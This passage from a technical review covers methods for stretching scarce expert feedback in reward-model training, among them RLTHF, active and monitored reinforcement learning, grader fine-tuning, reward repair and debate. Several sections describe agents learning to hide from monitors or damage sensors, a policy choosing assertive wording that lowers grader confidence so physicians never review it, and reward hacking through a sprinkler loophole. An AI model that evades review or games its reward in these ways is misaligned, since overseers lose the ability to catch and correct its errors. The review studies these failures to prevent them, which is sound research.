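3. The researchers sort the pairs by gap and look for two sharp bends in the resulting curve. They trust the labels above the upper bend, and treat those below the lower bend as the likeliest mistakes.
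4. People correct a batch of the suspect pairs. A few pairs contradict the learned pattern as strongly as the trusted pairs support it, and the method reverses their labels without asking anyone.
5. A new reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated several times to give it more influence, together with the machine labels that look reliable. The process then returns to step 3.

Xu and colleagues tested this on HH-RLHF, a set of conversations with AI assistants, and TL;DR, a set of summaries of online posts. GPT-4o supplied the first labels. To save human effort, they ran the corrections on a quarter of each dataset and used the final reward model to label the rest. On HH-RLHF, reward-model accuracy rose from 74.7% to 89.6% with human labels on 6% of the full dataset. On TL;DR, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with human labels on 7%. Training another reward model on the whole relabelled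 dataset raised accuracy to 91.8% on HH-RLHF and 89.6% on TL;DR.

They then trained language models with DPO on the different sets of labels. The table gives win rates against the model before DPO, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge.

| Labels used for DPO | Conversations | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with random pairs relabelled by people | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
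| All human | 55.7% | 60.2% |

RLTHF did better than full human labelling, which Xu and colleagues attribute to removing noisy and biased examples from the human data. That explanation is plausible for these datasets, but it implies that the human labels used for comparison were far from expert quality.

The comparison with random selection does not isolate the effect of targeted selection. As Xu and colleagues describe it, the random baseline simply mixed human labels into the machine ones, while RLTHF also repeated the human labels and left out doubtful machine labels. Targeted selection achieved very little without these two steps, as five rounds of human correction raised accuracy on HH-RLHF only from 75.0% to 75.8%, compared with 87.7% for the full method. Random selection with the same repetition and cleaning might have done much better than the baseline in the table, and a developer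 would most want to see that comparison.

Human labels were still essential, because repeating the process without them left accuracy at about the level of GPT-4o's labels. Correcting in several rounds improved accuracy by up to 4.2% over collecting all the human labels at once, but using more, smaller batches did not clearly help. Xu and colleagues recommend about two batches, which is practical if physicians take weeks to reply.

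RLTHF has a similar weakness to uncertainty sampling. If the first labeller consistently favours padded answers, the reward model learns this preference, and pairs labelled in favour of the padded answer end up among the trusted labels. The method could even reverse the few correct labels that favoured a shorter answer. Xu and colleagues do have people check a small sample of the trusted pairs, under 0.1% of the data, for signs that the labeller's judgments broadly fail to match the task. With 100,000 pairs, that is fewer than 100 checks. If 10% of the trusted labels were wrong, the checks would be expected to find at most about ten errors, and a developer looking only for a major mismatch might accept 90% agreement.

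Labeling the 6% share also takes a lot of time when the humans are physicians. Comparing 6,000 pairs at half an hour each would take 3,000 hours, ten times the hours in the medical developer's budget.

### Learning where to send each case

*Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda et al., 2024) comes closest to routing by expected benefit. It starts with preference data in which every pair has both a human label and an AI label. It trains a model to predict how well a reward model would perform if trained on a given mix of these labels, then chooses the mix with the best predicted performance. The chosen mixes produced better reward models than human or AI labels alone.

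This differs from predicting disagreement because it targets the performance of the trained model. A pair on which people and the AI often disagree may still be a poor use of human time if the human label is unreliable or affects little else. Banerjee and colleagues found no benefit from mixing human and machine-made data, which may be because they did not choose between individual cases. The two projects used different data and measured different things, so this explanation is uncertain.

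To build such a router, the medical developer would need answers that both the grader and the physicians had marked, and her random sample of 600 could serve. She could train graders on many different mixtures of the two sets of marks, test each grader on separate physician labels, and learn which features of an answer make a physician's mark worth buying. Training the graders costs little compared with buying labels. But 600 cases may be too few to reveal which features matter, and the router would have no basis for valuing labels on new kinds of answers that the policy later begins to give.

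### Agents that decide when to ask

All these rules select from a fixed collection of answers. In the active version of the 2016 formulation, the learner itself requests rewards as it goes along. Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, formalise this by putting a price on each request. At every step the agent chooses an action and also chooses whether to pay a query cost *c* to see the reward. Its objective is

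total reward − *c* × number of queries.

In active reinforcement learning, rewards the agent does not observe still count towards its total. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) gives the example of a trial of two cheap treatments in which doctors charge £5,000 to evaluate each patient. After 200 patients the treatments look almost equally good, and at some point another evaluation is no longer worth the money.

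A small example shows how to value one query. Suppose an assistant has *N* patients left and can give each of them advice A or advice B. Advice A is worth 0.6 per patient. Advice B is worth either 0.9 for every patient or 0.1 for every patient, with equal probability, and one physician's check would reveal which.

- Without a query, A is the better choice because B is worth only 0.5 on average. The total is 0.6*N*.
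- With one query, the assistant gives B to the first patient and pays *c*. If B is worth 0.9, it gives B to everyone else, and otherwise it returns to A. The other patients receive 0.75 on average, so the expected total is 0.5 − *c* + 0.75(*N* − 1).

The query is worth making if the second total is larger, which means *c* < 0.15*N* − 0.25. When *c* = 2, the query breaks even with 15 patients and gains 12.75 with 100. Trying B without querying the result would lose 0.1 on average, and the assistant would learn nothing from it.

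When results are noisy, the value of a single query can be misleading. Suppose that A succeeds 60% of the time and B either 70% or 40%, again with equal probability. After one success with B, its expected success rate rises from 55% to about 59%, still below A. One observation can never change the decision, so an assistant that considers only the next query would value it at zero and never make it. But after two successes the estimate is about 63%, and the assistant should switch to B. With 1,000 patients left, planning two queries from the start has an expected benefit of about 8.5 successes, for a total cost of 4.1 if *c* is 2.

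Krueger and colleagues show that this difficulty is general. In ordinary learning, telling two similar actions apart adds little to the loss because the worse action is only slightly worse. In active reinforcement learning, every comparison adds *c* to the loss, however similar the actions are. The unavoidable worst-case loss over *n* steps grows in proportion to *n*^(1/2) in an ordinary problem of this kind and *n*^(2/3) in the active version. If a run becomes a thousand times longer, that loss grows about 32-fold in the ordinary problem and 100-fold in the active one.

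For repeated choices between the same actions, the best strategy is to query for a while and then stop for good. An agent that stops querying has no reason to start again, because it learns nothing new and further information becomes less valuable as fewer steps remain. Krueger and colleagues' stopping rule estimates how many queries it would take for the second-best action to overtake the current best. The agent keeps querying only while the total cost of those queries is below a set multiple of the expected loss from committing now. In simulations of 10,000 steps, this rule never quite beat the best alternative, but it was more robust across different query costs.

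When an agent moves through a sequence of situations, some rewards are not worth asking for. If an assistant must always open the patient's record first, a grade for doing so cannot change its choices. In small tests by Krueger and colleagues, methods that estimated the value of each piece of information avoided such queries and did better in an environment with many unavoidable steps. They did worse in a simple chain of ten steps because they queried too much. When the penalty for each query was high, an agent that never queried did remarkably well in that chain. The researchers do not present these tests as a rigorous comparison.

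### Why ordinary exploration never asks

Many learning algorithms explore by assuming that an unfamiliar action is as good as the evidence allows, then trying it and correcting the assumption. Schulze and Evans explain why this fails when the agent must pay an amount *c* to see the reward. The algorithm plans as if its optimistic guesses were true, and an agent that already knows the rewards has no reason to pay to see them. Algorithms that learn the value of each action from experience also fail, because asking to see the reward always costs *c* more than taking the same action without asking, so they learn not to ask.

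Schulze and Evans' algorithm, BAMCP++, simulates possible futures and chooses the option with the best average result. Simulation reveals the value of a query only if the simulated agent uses what it learns. In an earlier algorithm, the simulated agent did not do this, and the algorithm queried far too rarely. BAMCP++ lets the simulated agent learn during each simulation and runs several simulations before it evaluates a branch.

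They compared it with two simpler rules. One, First-N, queries each action in each situation the first *N* times it comes up. The other adapts Krueger and colleagues' stopping rule. The table gives average returns. The fork environments have only one real choice, at either the start or the end of a path.

| Environment | BAMCP++ | First-N | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 random environments | 60.2 | 55.7 | 48.5 |
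| Late fork, 30 episodes | 27.4 | 25.6 | 25.7 |
| Early fork, 30 episodes | 23.8 | 23.7 | 22.8 |
| Late fork, 50 episodes | 43.5 | 45.2 | 42.1 |
| Early fork, 50 episodes | 32.9 | 42.9 | 39.3 |

First-N won all the 50-episode tests, including two that the table omits. BAMCP++ used the same number of simulations for each decision, even though longer problems have many more possible futures. Schulze and Evans add that the tests suited First-N because no reward was much noisier than the others. Even so, checking the first few examples of each kind of output is simple and takes little effort, and a developer should use a more elaborate method only if it performs better.

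### When the agent affects whether anyone is watching

In active reinforcement learning, the agent can always see the reward by accepting a penalty. A real reviewer may be busy or absent, and the agent's behaviour may affect what the reviewer can see. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) extends the framework to these cases.

A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of an agent's task. It specifies the possible states and actions, the probability that each action leads to each next state, and the reward. The monitored version adds a second process, the monitor, with its own states, actions and rewards. After each step the agent receives either a number or a blank, depending on the monitor's state and what the agent did to it. The agent should maximise the sum of the task's rewards and the monitor's rewards, including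 any it did not see. The monitor's reward can be negative, for example to penalise the use of a reviewer's time. Active reinforcement learning is the special case in which the agent always receives a number when it requests one.

Parisi and colleagues describe a household robot that learns from its owner and from sensors. If it spills water while the owner is out, nobody penalises it, but the spill is just as bad. The robot should not treat missing feedback as a sign that all behaviour is equally good, nor should it learn to avoid the owner or damage the sensors.

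Whether it learns to do so depends on what the training algorithm fills the blank with. Suppose rewards range from −1 to 1, and in a difficult case the careful action has a true reward of −0.1 and the careless one −0.8.

| Value used for an unseen reward | Careful, seen | Careful, unseen | Careless, unseen | What training favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | −0.1 | 0 | 0 | Avoiding observation, with no reason to be careful |
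| Best possible | −0.1 | 1 | 1 | Avoiding observation, with no reason to be careful |
| Worst possible | −0.1 | −1 | −1 | Being careful and staying visible |
| Accurate prediction | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.8 | Being careful, seen or unseen |

Filling in missing feedback with zeros gives the agent an incentive to hide whenever its best visible result is negative, which is likely in the hardest cases. Filling it in with an optimistic guess creates that incentive almost everywhere, and the agent never sees the evidence that would correct the guess. Either way, the agent can end up hiding without intending to deceive.

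### Algorithms for monitored tasks

*Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) illustrates the failure of optimism with a corridor that has a small coin at the near end and a large one at the far end. The agent sees what a coin is worth only if it first pushes a button, which carries a penalty. An optimistic agent assumes both coins are equally valuable, so it takes the nearer one without pushing the button. It never sees anything that would correct this assumption, so it repeats the choice forever.

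Their solution is to explore without consulting the reward estimates. The agent counts how often it has taken each action in each state and finds the least-tried combination. If the logarithm of the time elapsed, divided by that count, exceeds a threshold, the agent goes to try that combination. Otherwise it takes the action that currently looks best. To reach the combination quickly, it uses a separate set of estimates, which it can always update because they do not involve reward. With a threshold of 1, an agent that had taken 10,000 steps would explore if it had tried some combination nine times or fewer. Because the logarithm grows slowly, exploration takes up a shrinking share of the agent's time. Parisi and colleagues prove that the agent eventually learns the best policy if it can keep returning to every state and can sometimes see every reward.

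They tested this in small grid worlds with several kinds of monitor. One hid non-zero rewards half the time, one imposed a penalty of 0.2 for each request, and one offered many experts but made only one, chosen at random, available at any moment. Theirs was the only method that found the best policy in the vast majority of 100 runs for every combination of grid world and monitor. Optimism worked very well when all rewards were visible and actions had predictable results, but hiding rewards at random was enough to make it settle on worse policies.

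Some rewards may never become visible to the agent. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that seeks the policy that does best if every such reward takes its worst possible value. Assuming the worst from the start would discourage the agent from investigating, so the algorithm alternates between two kinds of episode. In "observe" episodes, the agent earns a bonus for reaching places where it might see a reward for the first time. In "optimize" episodes, it pursues the task and treats any reward it has never seen as the worst possible. Observe episodes become rarer as training continues.

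The algorithm outperformed the 2024 method in 43 of 48 test environments and matched it in the other five. It learned to reach its goal even when the monitor revealed rewards only 5% of the time, and it needed about 30% fewer steps when it was given the monitor's workings in advance. Kazemipour and colleagues prove a limit on the number of steps at which the agent's policy can be noticeably worse than the target. The limit doubles if the smallest chance of seeing an observable reward halves, and they show that no algorithm can make it much less sensitive to this chance.

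If the physician panel has no paediatricians, a medical assistant trained with pessimism would avoid advising on feverish infants, even when its advice would have been good.

These algorithms keep a separate count for each state and action, which is impossible for a language model that can write an unlimited number of different answers. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2026) instead uses neural networks, in a simulation of a robot watering plants in a house. One network learns to predict the reward from the steps where the robot saw it, then fills in the reward for the other steps. With this method, the robot learned nearly optimal behaviour even in some places where it could never see a reward. Treating unseen rewards as zero, or leaving those steps out of training, could lead to worse policies.

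The predictions can also be wrong in unfamiliar places. For example, a robot that has learned from ordinary houseplants might overwater a cactus in a room without a sensor. Mohammedalamen and Bowling train several reward predictors, sample some of them at each update, and improve the policy according to the average of the few in the sample that predict the lowest reward for it. This makes the robot more cautious where the predictors disagree. The method reduced the harmful behaviour, but it would not make the robot more cautious where all the predictors had learned the same mistake.

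### Selection rules that the policy can learn to avoid

Even a medical assistant that writes only one reply can affect whether a physician sees its work. Suppose the developer sends an answer to a physician whenever the grader's confidence is below 80%, and replaces the grader's score with the physician's. If a padded answer is written in hesitant language, the grader's confidence is 70%, so a physician checks it and gives it 0.4. If the same advice is written in assertive language, the grader's confidence is 95%, and the answer keeps the grader's score of 0.9. Training will favour the assertive version, and physicians will see fewer and fewer of the answers they most need to correct. Selecting cases by predicted disagreement has the same problem if the policy can find wording that lowers the predicted disagreement.

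If answers are selected for review at random, the policy cannot learn to avoid checks by changing its wording. The developer can also keep a selective rule if every answer has at least a small, known chance of review and she divides each correction by that answer's chance, as in the correction of individual rewards described earlier. Assertive wording then brings no advantage on average. But if the minimum chance is very low, the incentive remains during most updates, because no physician checks an assertive answer in them.

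## Teaching an automated grader from expert feedback during training

A developer can also use expert time to keep teaching the grader while the policy trains. If a physician explains once that aspirin is unsafe with warfarin and the grader learns this, the lesson applies to every later answer about aspirin, including the large majority that no physician will read. Ye and Benton's experiments on two tasks show how well this approach can work and how many expert labels it uses.

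### The update loop

The loop has four steps:

1. Train the policy against the grader.
2. Stop when the expert's scores begin to fall while the grader's still rise (over-optimisation), or after a fixed number of training steps.
3. Have the expert write feedback on outputs from the current policy.
4. Update the grader with this feedback, then resume training.

Stopping training in time matters because Ye and Benton found over-optimisation hard to reverse. At the part-time panel's pace of about seven weeks for 300 hours, three rounds of human feedback would require pausing training three times, for more than two weeks each. Continuing to train while the experts work would leave their feedback out of date.

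### Two tests with a model as the expert

Both tests used a much stronger language model in place of a human expert. This let Ye and Benton collect far more expert labels than would be practical in a human study, and compare each method with a run in which the expert scored everything.

In the first test, Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, learned to write short stories of about 1,000 words. It trained on 500 prompts, each suggesting a topic in one to five words, with Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert. In the second test, Claude Haiku 4.5 learned to plan the best first experiment for a research proposal in AI alignment. The prompts were about 300 real proposals from two research training programmes, and the expert was Claude Opus 4.5. In both tests, the expert wrote a detailed critique and then gave a score out of 100. The grader started as a copy of the model learning the task.

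They measured success by the performance gap recovered, starting from the policy's score before training instead of a weak labeller's score:

(expert score after the cheaper method − expert score before training) / (expert score after full expert supervision − expert score before training).

Full supervision raised the expert's score by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans.

A recovery of 100% means matching the result of full expert supervision, which can still fall short of the best possible result. When training continued for long enough on the expert's own scores, the policy's outputs became too similar, and Ye and Benton stopped the runs manually at that point. An expert who reads one story at a time cannot penalise a policy for writing nearly the same story every time.

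Training against the untaught grader, which had the same grading instructions as the expert, recovered 8% of the gap for stories and 39% for research plans. Even these figures depended on the expert, who checked the policy every 50 to 100 steps so that the researchers could keep the last version before its score fell. The researchers also tried using the expert's feedback to improve the policy's instructions without changing its weights. This recovered nothing for stories and 25% for plans.

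### Teaching through the prompt

The easiest way to teach a language-model grader is to change its instructions. In Ye and Benton's main version, the expert model saw ten outputs, with its own assessments and the grader's, and then wrote a rubric. This imitates a physician who reads ten answers, sees where the grader went wrong and writes better marking criteria.

Rubrics written from the same material varied a lot in quality, so for stories the researchers generated 20 and tested each on 800 outputs that the expert had scored. They averaged the scores from the best three rubrics and had the grader score each story six times to reduce noise. After every 50 training steps, the expert scored 100 new outputs. If the expert's average score had fallen by less than one standard deviation, training continued. Otherwise, the researchers generated new rubrics from the policy's latest outputs.

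Over four rounds, this recovered up to 35% of the gap on stories, using about 3,000 expert samples, roughly 50 times fewer than full supervision. Nearly all of the improvement came before the second round of rubrics. By then the policy's stories earned almost full marks, and new rubrics hardly lowered their scores, so the grader gave most stories similar rewards.

For research plans, rubrics recovered about 35% with 30 times fewer samples, less than the 39% the same grader had reached with its original instructions. A more capable grader may already apply most of the criteria a rubric would contain.

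Putting complete examples of the expert's grading in the prompt worked worse than rubrics, because the policy over-optimised against the examples sooner. Giving each story topic its own pair of graded examples recovered about 35%, but it used around 5,000 expert samples and did not help with research plans.

### Teaching through fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, which changes the grader's weights, worked much better. The grader first learned to reproduce the expert's full written assessments of the starting policy's outputs, including the scores. Then, at fixed intervals, the expert assessed a new batch of the current policy's outputs, and the grader trained on those assessments too.

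| Task and setting | First batch of expert samples | Each later batch | Training steps between batches | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, heavy | 20,000 | 10,000 | 800 | 100% |
| Stories, light | 9,000 | 4,500 | 500 | about 80% |
| Stories, ultra-light | 3,000 | 1,500 | 500 | about 80% |
| Research plans, heavy | 6,000 | 3,000 | 250 | 100% |
| Research plans, light | 3,000 | 1,500 | 250 | 100% |

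For stories, Ye and Benton report needing up to 20 times fewer samples to recover 80% of the gap, and 3 times fewer to recover all of it. For research plans, they recovered the whole gap with 10 times fewer samples. Tripling the data from the ultra-light to the light setting brought no improvement because training became unstable in later rounds in both settings. They kept the training configuration the same for a fair comparison, and think that adjusting it might prevent the instability.

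These are large reductions, but from a large baseline. If 3,000 samples is a 50-fold reduction, full supervision took about 150,000, and a twentieth of that is 7,500. The medical developer's 3,000 physician labels would cover the first ultra-light batch and leave none for later batches.

She cannot easily shrink the first batch either. After fine-tuning on only a few samples, the story grader agreed with the expert less than the untaught grader did. Agreement rose well above the untaught grader's level only with more data and repeated passes through it, so Ye and Benton recommend a large first batch. A developer with a few hundred labels would probably do better to write rubrics.

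### Why written feedback beat scores

Ye and Benton also trained a story grader to predict only the expert's score, using as many samples as in the heavy setting. The policy over-optimised against this grader within 200 steps in every round. Each update restored the grader's agreement with the expert on the policy's current stories, but that agreement collapsed again within a few hundred steps.

A likely reason is that a score doesn't show what was right or wrong with the answer. Suppose a physician gives the warfarin answer 4 out of 10. The grader might learn from that number alone to mark down aspirin, any suggestion of another painkiller, or short answers. All three rules could fit the current batch, but the policy could exploit the last two. If the physician writes that aspirin also raises the risk of bleeding, the grader can apply that reason even when the policy words its advice differently.

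Some of the difference between the two graders may instead come from reasoning before scoring. The grader trained on written assessments wrote its own assessment before giving each score, while the grader trained on scores gave only a number. Testing a grader that reasoned first but learned only from the expert's scores would have shown how much of the difference this explains.

Another variant is useful for human experts. Ye and Benton showed the grader an output and the expert's critique, and had it write its own assessment. They discarded any assessment that mentioned the critique, then trained the grader to write the rest without seeing the critique. This recovered about 80% of the gap, the same as training the grader to copy the expert's assessments with an equal amount of data. It worked equally well without the expert's scores, so physicians could write comments without having to agree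 on what each score means.

Their critiques would take a while to write, however. The stand-in expert was instructed to write detailed criticism that cited specific lines. If a comparable medical critique doubled the physician's time from six minutes to twelve, 300 hours would be enough for 1,500 critiques.

### Which outputs the expert should see

The loop collects feedback on the current policy's outputs because training exposes the grader's mistakes in these outputs. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) shows theoretically that a policy trained to maximise reward also tends to generate examples that are hard for the current reward model. This holds if training reveals the reward model's errors and the drift penalty is not too strong. On this view, over-optimisation produces the examples that are most useful for training the grader.

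The best evidence that fresh samples help comes from an extra experiment by Ye and Benton, who trained a new policy from scratch against each of the story graders from successive rounds. All the graders agreed with the expert about equally well on the starting policy's stories, but the later graders agreed with the expert better on stories written after several hundred steps of training. Training against the second-round or third-round grader recovered the full gap, while training against the first-round grader, which had been given only the starting policy's stories, did not. The later graders had also been given more expert samples in total, so quantity may explain part of the difference. The result is a good reason to consider restarting the policy once the grader has improved.

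Choosing among the current outputs made no difference. For graders taught through the prompt, Ye and Benton compared three ways of picking the examples from a pool of about 100:

- at random
- the outputs whose marks varied most, relative to their average, when the grader marked them ten times
- the outputs on which the grader and the expert disagreed most, which requires expert marks on the whole pool.

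None of the selection rules improved agreement with the expert, either at the start or after 350 steps. Two prompts written from the same examples differed more in agreement than the selection rules did on average. Since a prompt could use only five or ten examples, its wording mattered more than the choice of examples. It therefore made sense to write many prompts and test them. The comparison did not cover fine-tuning, where the grader learns from thousands of samples. It also provides little evidence about rare mistakes, which ten random answers will usually miss.

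### Predicting whether a grader will help

Ye and Benton used the advantage correlation to choose between graders without running the training. An output's advantage is its score minus the average score of the policy's outputs for the same prompt. Let *A*g be the advantage according to the grader and *A*e the advantage according to the expert. The derivation has three steps.

First, assume that a training step changes the probability of each output in proportion to its advantage:

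change in probability = η × current probability × *A*g,

where η is a small step size. Second, multiply each change by the expert's score and add them up. This gives the change in the average expert score for that prompt:

η × mean of (*A*g × expert score).

Third, write the expert score as the prompt's average plus *A*e. The grader's advantages average zero, so the prompt's average drops out and leaves

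η × mean of (*A*g × *A*e).

This is the covariance rule from the example with four kinds of answer, applied to one prompt at a time. Dividing the covariance by the spread of *A*g and the spread of *A*e gives a correlation, and averaging that over prompts gives the advantage correlation. If the advantage correlation is positive, training against the grader should raise the expert's score, at least at first.

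Comparing answers to the same prompt is essential. Suppose a physician scores two answers to a question about colds 0.9 and 0.8, and two answers to a question about warfarin 0.3 and 0.2. The grader scores the cold answers 0.8 and 0.9 and the warfarin answers 0.2 and 0.3. Across all four answers the ordinary correlation is 0.95, because both the physician and the grader score the warfarin answers lower. But the grader ranks the worse answer first on each question, so the advantage correlation is −1 and training on the grader's scores would make both kinds of advice worse.

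Ye and Benton found that measuring the correlation cleanly took about a thousand expert samples. By a standard approximation, if the true correlation is 0.5, the 95% margin of error is about 0.15 with 100 independent samples and 0.05 with 800. Their candidate prompts typically differed by about 0.1 in correlation, so 100 samples would often be too few to identify the better one. Outputs for the same prompt are also not fully independent, which widens the margins.

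Among graders made in similar ways, a higher correlation usually led to better training. But the correlation is a poor guide to when training should stop, because in some later rounds of the rubric experiment it was positive while the expert's score fell. A more exact estimate based on the model's gradients had the same weakness, overwhelmingly predicting improvement even when the score was falling.

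One problem is that the derivation describes a single small step and treats outputs as independent, whereas a real update that makes one story more likely also affects many similar ones. Another cause, Ye and Benton suggest, is that gains tend to be gradual and losses sudden. A policy can quickly slip into incoherent, invented or very long text, and such outputs are too rare beforehand to affect the correlation much. In one run, the expert's score dropped sharply around step 700 as stories grew extremely long and switched languages.

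Averaging the correlation across questions can also mislead. Suppose there are ten questions and the training algorithm, like many, rescales the grader's marks to have the same spread on each. On nine questions the correlation is 0.4 and the physician's scores differ by only about 2 points. On the tenth it is −0.8 and they differ by about 20. The average correlation is 0.28, which looks encouraging, but it gives every question equal weight. The predicted change depends on the correlation times the spread of the physician's scores, so the tenth question matters more than the other nine combined. That product averages −0.88, so training is expected to do harm.

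### The cost of checking

In the experiments with prompts, checking used far more expert samples than teaching. Each rubric used ten assessed stories, while one measurement of the correlation used 800. Ye and Benton reduced the number of new expert samples they needed by keeping every expert assessment in a pool, so that samples collected to check the policy could later help to write or test a rubric.

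A medical developer could not follow the same schedule. At 64 outputs per training step, as in the story run, 100,000 answers would take about 1,560 steps. Checking 100 answers every 50 steps would require about 3,100 physician labels, slightly more than her whole budget. Measuring the correlation once would take another 800.

Smaller checks would miss small declines. If physicians' scores vary between answers with a standard deviation of 20 points out of 100, the difference in average score between two checks of 100 answers has a margin of error of about 5.5 points. A decline of 2 points per check could continue for several rounds before she noticed. She would do better to pool several checks and look for a trend.

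Ye and Benton's fine-tuned graders were robust enough that they could update them on a fixed schedule, without frequent checks to decide when an update was needed. The expert could then spend more of their effort teaching the graders. A developer training on a new task would still need some checks, because she wouldn't know in advance which schedule was safe.

The evidence for the approach is promising but narrow. Ye and Benton studied two writing tasks and ran each method only once or twice, and runs with identical data sometimes differed noticeably. A stand-in expert also never tires and always follows the same instructions, while physicians on a panel would bring different habits and specialities to their critiques.

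### Repairing a hand-written reward

A language-model grader can learn from a written critique, but many reinforcement learning systems use a reward formula that a designer wrote by hand. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the formula and learn a correction to add to it:

repaired reward = hand-written reward + learned correction.

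Their method, preference-based reward repair, also works in rounds. Each round trains a policy on the current reward, and the expert compares its behaviour with that of a reference policy, such as an older system or a policy that imitates a few human demonstrations. The method then fits the reward correction to all the comparisons so far, and the next round trains a policy on the repaired reward.

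A comparison alone doesn't determine which reward to correct. Suppose the formula gives 9 to an attempt that exploits a loophole and 7 to an ordinary attempt by the reference policy, but the expert prefers the ordinary one. In the standard model of preferences, the probability that the expert prefers the first of two attempts is 1/(1 + exp(−*d*)), where *d* is the first attempt's reward minus the second's. Taking the ordinary attempt as the first, *d* = 7 − 9 = −2, so the expert's choice has a probability of only 12%. Either subtracting 4 from the exploit's reward or adding 4 to the ordinary attempt's reward raises this to 88%.

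Subtracting is usually better because it makes the loophole worth less than every ordinary attempt that earned 7, while adding 4 to one attempt leaves the loophole worth more than all the rest. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore minimise a loss with three parts. The first penalises a repaired reward that contradicts the expert's comparisons. The second discourages any correction where the original formula already ranked the pair correctly. Where the formula ranked the pair wrongly, the third discourages changing the reward for the attempt the expert preferred, so most of the correction falls on the other one. The last two parts count for less as comparisons accumulate, in case the formula's problem was that it rewarded something too little.

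They tested the method in four simulations of the kinds Liu and colleagues used for robust optimisation: traffic, pandemic policy, blood-glucose control and tomato watering. After two updates, it outperformed every alternative in three of them, and in traffic it matched a method that learned the whole reward from comparisons. By the end, it matched or outperformed every alternative in every simulation, and its policies were better than the reference policies in all four. Each result is an average of three runs.

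In the pandemic simulation, the original formula omitted the political damage caused by lockdowns, and training on it produced strict lockdowns even when few people were infected. Repairing the formula using comparisons with the reference policy added the missing penalty for this side effect, without anyone having to specify it.

It was important to compare the current policy's attempts with those of a reference policy. In the tomato simulation, a sprinkler makes dry tomatoes look watered, so the original formula rewards the agent for standing at the sprinkler. A rival method compared only the current policy's own attempts, nearly all of which headed for the sprinkler. It learned to value the few tomatoes along the way and never found the other tomatoes. For the same reason, a physician who compares eight padded answers may teach the grader little about padding, so the developer should include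 some plain answers from an earlier version of the assistant. The reference policy need not be good, since the method still matched or beat the alternatives with a randomly initialised one.

Learning the reward from scratch failed in a different way. After 1,800 comparisons that favored visiting more tomatoes, the learned reward counted every visit, and the agent returned to the same tomato repeatedly. The hand-written formula already included the rule that only the first watering counts.

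The number of comparisons is a serious obstacle. Each round used 361 in the traffic and tomato simulations, 1,521 for glucose and 6,241 for the pandemic. At half an hour each, 361 comparisons would take a physician about 180 hours. The researchers compared every attempt by one policy with every attempt by the other, so the 361 pairs came from only 19 attempts by each. An expert could reduce the work by scoring each of the 38 attempts once and deriving all the comparisons from those scores, although one careless score would then affect 19 comparisons.

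Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues generated all of these comparisons from the true reward, with random errors, rather than collecting them from people. They also prove that once the policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy, but the proof assumes error-free comparisons of a particular kind. In the glucose simulation, optimising the repaired reward for longer than the researchers had during repair eventually made the policy worse.

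### Adding a critic

Giving a weak grader an argument to check can also improve its labels. In a debate, one model defends an answer, another may attack it, and a judge decides. This is meant to let the judge confirm flaws that others point out, even if it could not have found them alone. In the warfarin case, a critic might object that aspirin also increases bleeding, and the grader could then consider a risk missing from its rubric.

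*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this on programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, which consists of abstract grid puzzles. A strong model wrote an answer and argued for it. The same model, acting as a critic, then agreed or disagreed with the answer and gave reasons. A weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. The baseline, called consultancy, had no critic. In both setups, the strong model never had to defend a position it considered false.

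The researchers measured the judge by macro-F1. The F1 score for correct answers combines the share of correct answers that the judge approves with the share of its approvals that are correct. Macro-F1 averages this with the equivalent score for wrong answers, so a judge cannot do well by approving everything. If 70% of answers are correct, approving all of them gives 70% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 41%.

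| Task | Strong model | Judge | Change in macro-F1 from debate | Judge did its own check, consultancy | Judge did its own check, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
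| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The first three gains are statistically significant and the last two changes are not. The last two columns come from a review of transcripts and count only correct verdicts.

Where debate helped, the judge's false positive rate (how often it approved wrong answers) fell by 7 to 10 points, while it rejected correct answers about as often as before. Reducing wrongful approvals is more valuable for training than reducing wrongful rejections, because approving bad answers did much more damage than rejecting good ones in the corrupted-checker experiments of Egashira and colleagues.

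In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's claim itself. In the failed pairings (the last two rows), the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of checking it. The experiment cannot show which condition matters more, because it had only five pairings and both conditions failed together.

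Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. In 94% to 99% of the cases where debate helped, the verdict after that statement alone matched the verdict after the full debate, so a developer can skip the rebuttals. Adding a second model that independently answered and defended its own solution was no substitute for the critic. It made no clear difference with the larger Qwen judge and lowered macro-F1 by 5.6 points with the smaller one.

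The critic helped less when the judge was more accurate without it. A simpler judging prompt improved the judge's accuracy without a critic, which halved the 14-point gain in the first row to 7.3 points. Replacing the 35-billion-parameter judge with the 122-billion-parameter model reduced the gain to 3.3 points. Given only the answer, the small judge scored 66% and the large one 80%, but with the critic's first statement both scored about 85%. A developer who can run a large critic should therefore first try using that model as the grader.

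The developer should also try using the critic's verdict directly. In the three successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 with a critic was within 3 points of the critic's own, so the judge added little accuracy. A separate judge makes more sense if she has reason to distrust the stronger model, for example because training may have taught it to approve answers like its own.

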